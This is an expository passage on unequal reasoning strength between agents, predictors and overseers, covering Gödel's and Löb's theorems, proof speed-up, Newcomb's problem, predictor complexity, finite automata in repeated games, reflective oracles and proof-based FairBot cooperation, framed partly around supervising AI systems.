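# Unequal reasoning strength between an agent and its predictor, opponent or overseer

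## What makes one reasoner stronger than another

Reasoning strength is unequal when an agent reasons better or worse than the party that predicts it, plays against it or supervises it. One side may start from stronger axioms, search longer for an answer, hold more in memory, or do better at the task. Logicians and game theorists have studied such mismatches for decades, mostly with idealised reasoners that act on what they can prove. Researchers who work on AI supervision now study them with people and language models as the reasoners.

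An overseer, a person or system that must judge or approve what another does, can sometimes verify an argument it could not have found. Suppose an assistant gives a supervisor a mathematical argument of four hundred lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The supervisor can confirm that the conclusion holds by checking every step by hand in a week, yet could not have found the argument in a lifetime. This gap between checking and finding has a firm basis in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof, but that for any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof.

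If the length of the proof is capped, the search always ends, and the question becomes how long it takes. In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how many steps the best possible machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Trying every string takes a number of steps exponential in n, but Gödel thought it quite possible that some machine needs only about n or n² steps. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, points out that such a machine would settle the open problem P versus NP by showing that the two are equal, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Buss doubts that the machine exists, on the premise that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for people and computers, even when they work together. That premise rests on experience, and Buss has proved only a much weaker lower bound, which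 excludes machines whose running time grows more slowly than n. So the supervisor's predicament, which is a theorem when proofs can be any length, is still a conjecture when their length is bounded.

### Formal systems and the tower above Peano Arithmetic

The supervisor's rule book is a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for building proofs, explicit enough that a machine can check each step. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. This is a minimal demand, since an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

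The usual base system is Peano Arithmetic (PA). It has axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an axiom of induction for every formula in its language. By this axiom, if 0 has the property that the formula describes, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. It can prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that every whole-number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it.

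Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a more systematic example. Proofs are finite strings, so one can code them as numbers, and "φ has a proof in PA" becomes a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent, meaning that it has no proof of a contradiction. The theorem is that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. The same holds for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, including ZFC. A different system can still prove such a system's consistency, as ZFC does for PA.

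The simplest way to strengthen PA is to add its own consistency as an axiom. Repeating this produces a tower of theories, in which PA+0 is PA and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) writes that added axiom as ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes. Each level adds a box. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. If PA is sound, then every level of the tower is sound, and each level proves something that the level below does not.

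A system that proves more theorems may prove false ones, however. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, one can add the axiom □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent, without creating a contradiction. The resulting system is consistent and proves everything PA proves and more, but it is unsound because the new axiom is false. It ranks neither above nor below PA+1, because each proves a statement that the other refutes. So two reasoners' axioms cannot always be ranked by strength.

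### Löb's theorem

Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a related limit for individual statements: if PA proves "if A has a proof, then A is true", or □A → A, then PA proves A. So PA can prove its own reliability about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was open at the time. Someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true will still readily accept that it is true if it has a proof. But if PA proved that conditional, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

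The argument needs three facts about □, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions. First, whenever PA proves A, it also proves □A. Second, PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), meaning that if an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is its consequent. Third, PA proves □A → □□A. The argument also needs the diagonal lemma, which for any property expressible in arithmetic gives a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Now suppose that PA proves □A → A.

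1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. Because PA proves this equivalence, it proves □B → □(□B → A), and hence □B → (□□B → □A).
3. PA also proves □B → □□B, so the result shortens to □B → □A.
4. The supposition □A → A turns this into □B → A.
5. But □B → A is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, therefore □B, and therefore A.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The claim ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would prove a contradiction. Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) proves both theorems in Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if each step obeys the rules. Earlier machine-checked versions of Gödel's second theorem assumed some of the necessary facts or worked with finite sets instead of arithmetic. Löb's theorem matters for overseers because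 it limits how far a reasoner can endorse in advance its own proofs or those of another reasoner with the same axioms.

### Axioms, budgets, memory and skill

Axiom strength is how much a system can prove when proofs can be any length. A real reasoner can only search through proofs up to some maximum length, which is its proof budget. Critch measures length in symbols rather than lines, because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long to fit on any physical computer. The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

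More running time increases a reasoner's proof budget, but only slightly if it searches by brute force. Over an alphabet of 50 symbols, each additional symbol multiplies the number of candidate strings by 50, so a computer a thousand times faster extends the search by fewer than two symbols. Brute-force search can use very little memory. A program that writes out one candidate, checks it and erases it before trying the next needs little more room than the longest candidate takes up, though it may run for longer than the age of the universe. Practical provers store intermediate results to save time, so they can run out of memory before they run out of time.

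Measured skill is how often a person or program gets some kind of task right, such as winning games, solving problems or spotting errors. It is not defined by a formal system. A capability gap is a measured difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. Critch mentions a Go player who realises midway through a game that a newcomer is far stronger mentally, and resigns to limit the losses. The player has estimated a difference in skill without knowing the opponent's axioms or running time. Such estimates depend on the task used, and applying a theorem about proof budgets to them requires further argument.

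The measures come apart easily. Let one reasoner search all PA proofs, however long, and another only those ZFC proofs that have at most a million symbols. The PA searcher will never find a proof of Goodstein's theorem. The ZFC searcher may well find one, given sensible abbreviations. On the other hand, there are only finitely many strings of up to a million symbols, so almost all theorems of PA lie beyond the ZFC searcher and within reach of its rival. Which of them is stronger depends on the statements that matter. (The PA searcher is also an idealisation, since on a statement that has no proof its search never stops.)

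### Speed-up

A reasoner's axioms affect how much computing power it needs, because a new axiom brings new theorems and also shortens the proofs of some old ones. In 1936 Gödel announced a result about this for a hierarchy that begins with PA and adds sets of numbers, then sets of such sets, and so on. Moving up one level shortens some proofs so much that no computable function can bound the saving. Gödel published no proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the claim for proof length measured in symbols. Gödel had measured length in steps, and Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for that measure.

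Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked in Lean, applies to the tower PA+n. It concerns a system T, such as PA, and any statement σ that T does not prove, such as the consistency of T. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, T has a theorem whose shortest proof in T is longer than f(k), where k is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in T+σ.

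Suppose some computable function f did bound the saving. For any statement φ, "σ or φ" has a trivial proof in T+σ, whose length we can compute. Given the bound, we could then find out whether T proves "σ or φ" by checking finitely many T-proofs. T proves "σ or φ" exactly when φ follows from T plus the negation of σ, so we could decide that too. But T plus the negation of σ is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, so no procedure decides what follows from it.

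For each particular n, PA proves that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. As Buss recounts, Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, and Pudlák later raised the bound, for a suitable version of arithmetic, to n divided by the square of its logarithm. PA+1 has the claim for all n as an axiom, so its proof only has to substitute the particular n, and the proof's length grows with the number of digits of n. For n = 10^100, the proof in PA+1 takes a few hundred symbols plus a fixed overhead, while the proof in PA takes at least 10^95 symbols, up to a constant factor.

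Speed-up also occurs without sentences about proofs, which may look contrived. George Boolos found a small valid argument, with five axioms, about a very fast-growing function. In first-order logic, which can generalise only about individuals, its shortest derivation without intermediate lemmas is too long to write down in this universe. Boolos gave a short derivation in second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that allowing lemmas would not solve the problem in first-order logic, because first-order logic cannot express the lemma needed.

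In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated provers, which found a short proof once people had supplied suitable shorthand notations. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* reports that a single hand-written definition is enough for the provers to finish in milliseconds. A person still had to choose that definition, so the stronger logic only partly explains the result.

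Speed-up can occur even between systems of equal axiom strength. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and no multiplication, has two natural sets of axioms that prove the same statements. One set includes induction for every formula. The other instead has, for each prime p, an axiom that every number leaves exactly one remainder on division by p. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares the lengths of proofs from each set that division with remainder works for every divisor up to 2^(2^n). With induction, the proof's length is polynomial in n. Without it, the proof has to use the axiom for some prime close to 2^(2^n), and writing out that one axiom takes more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols. At n = 6, this is over nine quintillion.

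So stronger or better-chosen axioms partly substitute for computing power. Computing power can't substitute for stronger axioms, since no budget lets PA prove its own consistency. Stronger axioms also help with only some theorems, and the reasoner still has to find the short proof. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) says only that shorter proofs seem easier to find, by hand or by machine. Budgets also matter within a single system. Saitou and Noguchi construct sentences that PA does prove, but only with proofs that no human could write down or read.

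*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) presents a result of Pavel Hrubeš that is more encouraging for the weaker party. One can sometimes extend a system by a true sentence that it does not prove, and the original system will still have, for each n, a proof of length polynomial in n that the extension yields no contradiction within n symbols. In such cases a weaker reasoner can show, with a proof of manageable length, that a slightly stronger one is free of contradictions up to a chosen length.

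### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Proofs start to affect payoffs once reasoners have to act on what they can establish about each other. Much of the theory uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
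| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone), even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium if each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest program that achieves mutual cooperation cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so anyone who submits something else meets defection. This arrangement is brittle, because the two programs defect if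 one copy has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails, as Barasz and colleagues note, because two programs that both try this simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and let □A be the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves A. PA can prove from FairBot's code that □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A. The two copies therefore cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Critch's bounded form of the theorem extends the result to programs with large but finite proof budgets. Each program's move depends on which proofs it can find, and therefore on its axioms and its budget.

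Barasz and colleagues call the source-code game analogous to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor, a party whose own move depends on its forecast of the agent's choice, puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In the source-code game, each program is both agent and predictor.

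Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, favours taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect on learning of it, favours taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about either choice, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

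The standard problem takes the predictor's accuracy as given. It leaves open how much reasoning the predictor needs to be that accurate, and what happens if the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing.

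## Theorems on how strong a predictor must be

A predictor fails completely against an agent that can run it and then do the opposite. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's source code and forecasts whether the agent will take one box or both. An agent with a copy of the predictor's program can run it on its own source code, see the forecast, and choose the other option, making the forecast wrong in either case. Improving the predictor does not help if the agent can run the improved version too. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization, after Georg Cantor's diagonal proof that no list contains every real number.

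Now suppose the predictor always answers within T steps. An agent with the predictor's program built in needs those T steps, plus a fixed number to write out its own source code and one or two to reverse the answer. The extra steps don't grow with T, so against a predictor that takes a billion steps, the agent needs barely more than a billion. An agent that must handle any predictor it is given needs a general interpreter, which is slower. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that, for Turing machines with several tapes, interpreting T steps takes at most a constant times T log T steps. When T is a billion, that bound is about 30 billion times the constant.

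Simulating the agent doesn't help a predictor that must answer by step T. The agent chooses only after the T-step computation has finished, so the predictor runs out of time before its simulation reaches the choice. A predictor with a time budget well above the agent's total running time can run the agent to the end and read off the choice, but a still slower agent can then do the opposite of what that predictor says. Complexity theorists use the same construction to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that giving machines sufficiently more time lets them solve additional problems.

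No predictor is right about every agent that has more computing time than the predictor, but many such agents are still easy to predict. For example, a program may compute for a century and then take one box regardless of the result, which a predictor can discover immediately by reading the program's last line. To escape prediction, an agent needs the predictor's program or output, enough time to use it, and a reason to be unpredictable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may have no such reason, because working out the prediction can lose it money. Diagonalization also applies to predicting an agent's moves rather than the result. A spectator can expect a much stronger chess player to win without being able to predict any of the player's moves.

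### Why general predictors must be complex

Often a predictor can't read the other party's program and has to go by past behaviour. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies this case with infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The predictor sees the symbols so far and guesses the next one, and it learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. The predictors have unlimited time, memory and data.

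Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even one that begins with a billion random bits. But no simple predictor learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Suppose a predictor 10,000 bits long could learn every sequence of complexity up to 20,000. We can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor and a short loop of perhaps 500 bits, so the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,500. The predictor should therefore learn it, but it gets every symbol wrong.

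A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n, minus a constant. Legg also constructed one that needs only about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so the bound is nearly exact. Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor, because the program that generates the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities and write down whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The guesses are then hardly better than coin tosses.

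How much this matters for real agents depends on speed, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn take an enormous time to compute. Legg showed that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, appears within 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. Guessing the 101st symbol this way can take more than 10^60 steps. A short predictor can therefore learn to predict any agent that acts at a practical speed, but only if it has vastly more time than the agent. If its time is limited too, the original argument applies again, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. Legg points out that powerful predictors must then be complex on measures that count time or memory as well.

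Complexity also limits what anyone can prove about a predictor. Legg proved that, in any formal system that can express the claim "this predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n", no true claim of this form is provable once n is large enough, although infinitely many predictors satisfy it. If the system did prove such a claim for some very large n, a short program could search through the system's proofs until it found one, then output the predictor named in it. The program would need only the axioms and rules, the search code, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. But the predictor has complexity of about n, so a much shorter program can't output it.

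Legg modelled this proof on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. Legg assumes only that the system is consistent, but the argument also requires it to be sound about predictors, meaning that any claim it proves about a predictor is true.

These powerful predictors still exist. Legg's nearly optimal predictor includes a built-in constant, the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. That number is below 2^(n+1), so a mathematician can write a finite list of candidate predictors and prove that at least one of them works. For large n, though, no proof in the system identifies which one. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

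### Rational players who cannot predict each other

In a game, each player predicts the other and acts on the prediction, which may make the other player's prediction wrong. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves that this can prevent even players with unlimited reasoning power from predicting each other well. Their example is matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn up heads or tails. A wins a dollar if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. Neither player can then foresee the other's move, but both can know its probability, which Foster and Young count as good prediction.

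In the next version of the game, four different prizes replace the dollar. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player showed heads. Each player knows how much the prizes are worth to them but not to the other player, and they play once a day.

Suppose that on some day both predict well. If A were certain to show heads, B would foresee it and show tails, and A would foresee that and switch to tails. One player would likewise switch from any other pair of certain moves, so at least one player must randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options have exactly the same expected value. For example, if B expects heads from A with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if its values for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation. After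 ten days of play, B has only finitely many possible forecasts, each with its own equation. If B's values are drawn at random from a continuous range, they satisfy any of these equations with probability zero. So at least one player is predicting badly.

The players in this version ignore the future, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who care about it. The theorem holds for every two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) with finitely many actions in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount shifts each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff learns the shift. If the shifts are small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict, whatever the players believed at the start and however they learn from the moves they observe. Play also fails to come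 close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts falls to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. According to the published abstract, substantial errors occur "a positive fraction of the time", so both forecasts may still be good on many days.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. They called this probability a grain of truth. In Foster and Young's games, for almost every draw of the payoffs, the players cannot both have a grain of truth.

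Prediction can therefore fail even when the players are equally strong. But the result depends on perfect rationality. The proof would no longer apply if a player tolerated a tiny loss, because that player could randomise without being exactly indifferent between the moves. An observer may also still be able to predict the overall pattern of play. Foster and Young mention fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the other will choose heads as often as before. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the moves then approach the equilibrium, so an observer can forecast the averages while the players keep mispredicting each other.

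### Cooperation between machines with limited memory

Saying how much stronger a predictor must be requires a measure of strength. Game theorists have used the number of states in a finite automaton, a simple machine that plays a game repeatedly. Each state fixes a move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. Two states are enough for tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The number of states measures memory because a machine's current state is its only record of the past.

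Limited memory can make cooperation possible where unlimited players would defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated T times, where both players know T, unlimited players defect throughout in every equilibrium. Both defect in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Suppose instead that both players must use machines with at least two but fewer than T states, and that each machine cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. A machine that first defects in the last round has to count to T, which takes T states. A smaller machine that defects must do so earlier. With the payoffs used above, it then gains 1 in that round and loses at least 1 in each later round, so it can't do better than by cooperating.

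Machines with T or more states can count to the end, and for them the equilibrium requires randomisation. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that near-cooperation is still possible. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (Neyman 1997) states that for every whole number k and every sufficiently large T, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, then some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. If T = 10,000 is large enough for k = 2, the machines could have anywhere from 100 to 100 million states.

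Neyman's survey contains a more general theorem that allows the two machines to be very unequal in size. It limits only the smaller machine, whose number of states must keep growing with T, but more slowly than any exponential function of T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, near-cooperation is then an equilibrium outcome however large the other machine is. If both machines have more than exp(cT) states, for some constant c that depends on the game, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players, and cooperation disappears.

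### How many states it takes to exploit a smaller machine

Players in a zero-sum game cannot both gain by cooperating, so extra memory is useful only for exploiting the opponent. Ben-Porath (1991) studied how much extra memory this takes in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, which was published in a journal in 1993. Each player chooses a finite automaton, possibly at random, before an infinitely repeated game begins, and the payoff is the long-run average per round.

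The two benchmarks are the value of the one-shot game, which is the payoff a player can guarantee by randomising well, and the pure maxmin, which is the payoff the player can guarantee with a fixed move that the opponent foresees. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, the value is 0 and the pure maxmin is −1. Ben-Porath's results concern a player with n states who faces an opponent with m(n) states, where m(n) is at least n.

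- If (log m(n))/n tends to 0 as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the one-shot game. This covers every polynomial, so even n^100 states gain the larger machine nothing in the limit.
- If m(n) is at least n times the number of different n-state machines, the larger machine holds the smaller one to its pure maxmin. In matching pennies it wins every round from some point on. The required size grows like exp(c n log n) for a constant c.

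In matching pennies, the small player can protect itself by secretly tossing a fair coin n times before play and building an n-state machine that plays the results in order. The machine repeats this cycle forever, whatever its opponent does.

At the start of a cycle, everything an opponent with m states remembers is held in its current state. If that state were chosen without reference to the coin tosses, each of its guesses over the next n rounds would be right with probability exactly 1/2, whatever it learned during the cycle, because each toss is independent of the earlier ones. The probability of guessing more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the cycle correctly would then be at most exp(−2ε²n). In later cycles the opponent may start in whichever of its m states suits the tosses best, which multiplies the probability by at most m. With a cycle of 10,000 tosses and an opponent with 100 million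 states, the probability that the opponent ever guesses more than 55 per cent of a cycle correctly is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

An opponent wins if it can store the whole cycle. It needs 2^n − 1 states to record the first n moves, because it must distinguish every possible beginning, plus a loop of n states for each of the 2^n possible cycles. For n = 20 this is about 22 million states, and the opponent wins every round after the twentieth.

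A machine that beats every n-state machine, including those that react to their opponent, needs a more elaborate design. Ben-Porath's machine in effect works through a list of all n-state machines, playing the best reply to one until a lost round refutes the guess, then moving on to the next. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) noticed that in matching pennies most of this list is unnecessary, because winning every round from now on only requires information about how the opponent behaves while losing. There are far fewer such patterns than machines, and Makarov showed that a machine can eventually reach the right one by trying them in a suitable order, with repetitions.

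The number of states needed falls from n^(2n+2) × 2^n to 2^n times a polynomial in n. For n = 10, it falls from about 10^25 to under 10^9. Makarov also proved that no machine with substantially fewer than 2^n states suffices.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, located the threshold for zero-sum games in general. If the players have a and b possible moves, and c is the smaller of these numbers, then about c^n states are enough to predict an n-state opponent effectively in every game with those moves, and for some games a smaller exponential rate is not enough. In matching pennies, c is 2. The n-state player's average payoff tends to −1, which means losing nearly every round, against an opponent with 2.001^n states, but stays slightly above −1 against one with 1.999^n states. The larger player's advantage therefore grows gradually below the threshold. The paper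 left open how it grows between subexponential sizes, where it is zero, and 2^n.

A player with a large memory also needs many rounds to benefit from it. Neyman and Spencer report that if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, a player with unlimited memory can hold an n-state machine's payoff close to its pure maxmin. Neyman conjectures that in games much shorter than n log n rounds, a player gains nothing even from unlimited memory. This seems plausible, because specifying an n-state machine takes on the order of n log n bits, and each round of matching pennies reveals at most one bit.

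The exponential threshold results partly from how the model measures strength. A machine with 10,000 states needs only 14 bits to track its position in a cycle of 10,000 coin tosses, while an opponent needs 10,000 bits to remember the tosses. The machine's fixed design also contains the tosses, but the model doesn't count that storage. On an ordinary computer, both programs would have to store the tosses, and the difference in memory would mostly disappear. The theorems apply best where one side can prepare a long secret in advance and the other has to learn it during play.

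Results are similar when memory is measured in other ways. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player who remembers only the last n rounds is safe, in the limit, from one who remembers any number of rounds polynomial in n. Teamwork seems to add little, since Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2015) found in *The complexity of interacting automata* that two coordinated machines with m states each are in some respects equivalent to one machine with about m log m states.

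### What randomness is worth to the weaker side

The small machine is safe only if its coin tosses stay secret. An opponent that knew the cycle could copy it with n states of its own and win every round. A large enough machine does not need to randomise or keep its cycle secret. Neyman showed that if n is much greater than m log m, some fixed cycle of length n guarantees nearly the value of the game against every machine with m states, even if the opponent's designer knows the cycle. A machine with only m states cannot track its place in the cycle well enough to exploit it.

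Fresh randomness protects a machine better than stored randomness. A machine with a single state that tosses a new coin every round breaks even on average at matching pennies against any opponent that can't see the coin. Neyman remarks that the theory of two-player zero-sum games becomes trivial once machines can toss new coins. A machine that repeats a secret cycle of n stored tosses is protected only until its opponent's memory approaches 2^n states. A predictor can also use fresh tosses. If it guesses each of two options with probability 1/2, an agent that has its program but can't see the tosses can't make it wrong more than half the time on average.

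But randomizing with a coin can't give the weaker player an advantage. It guarantees at most the value of the one-shot game, which in matching pennies means breaking even. If a game's value equals its pure maxmin, the weaker player has a fixed move that guarantees this value even when the opponent foresees it, so randomness adds nothing. Randomness also doesn't help a player who wants to be predicted correctly, as when two programs cooperate because each can establish that the other will.

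### Reflective oracles

Players of equal strength face the problem that each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Randomness offers a way out here too. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles for this purpose. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions directly, without any computation. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer is yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs that it describes can consult the same oracle, even about themselves. (For a program that may never halt, the oracle also decides how to distribute the missing probability between the possible outputs.)

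Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would be false because the program would output 0, and a definite no would be false because it would output 1. But the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is allowed. Doing the opposite of the answer therefore doesn't make the forecast wrong as a statement of probability.

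Reflective oracles can't be computed, but they are much weaker than an oracle for the halting problem, which would determine whether any given program ever stops. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain that the random answers remove the information needed to decide halting. They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a computer can produce a series of approximations that converge on its answers. There is no way to compute how close the approximation is at any given stage.

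This supplies the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer asked for. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects the 2016 work. Its class of strategies consists of all those that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face, so such players can give positive probability to each other's real strategies. In a known game that repeats forever, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little enough about the future, both end up choosing heads about half the time, although neither set out to randomise.

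Wyeth and colleagues proved a similar result for players who do not know the game. Each player repeatedly picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. With a limit-computable oracle, these strategies are limit-computable too. For any computable game and any fixed margin, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best reply tends to 1.

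Foster and Young's theorem is consistent with these results because it shifts the payoffs by random real numbers from an interval. Wyeth and colleagues allow only countably many strategies and games, so almost all of those shifts fall outside their setting. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs and can make the expected values of heads and tails exactly equal, which happens with probability zero in Foster and Young's games.

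However, all players must consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ in how they answer questions that the definition leaves open. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. If equally powerful players use different reflective oracles, the theorems do not guarantee that either will learn to predict the other.

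## Theorems on proof-based players with different axioms

Players who predict each other by proof need neither a shared oracle nor the same axioms. They can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if both their systems contain a weaker system that is strong enough for Löb's theorem. In the source-code game of Barasz and colleagues, proofs can be any length, and a search counts as failed if no proof exists. As before, players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0.

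Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. The short proof given earlier treats the two copies as a single program, which hides how each move depends on the other. Barasz and colleagues therefore also give a proof for two separate implementations, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, which might be written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1, so that A ∧ B means both cooperate.

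1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

FairBot 1 therefore finds a proof of B, FairBot 2 finds a proof of A, and both cooperate. The result is mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection because each program cooperates if its proof search succeeds and defects if it fails. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous.

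### FairBots that search different systems

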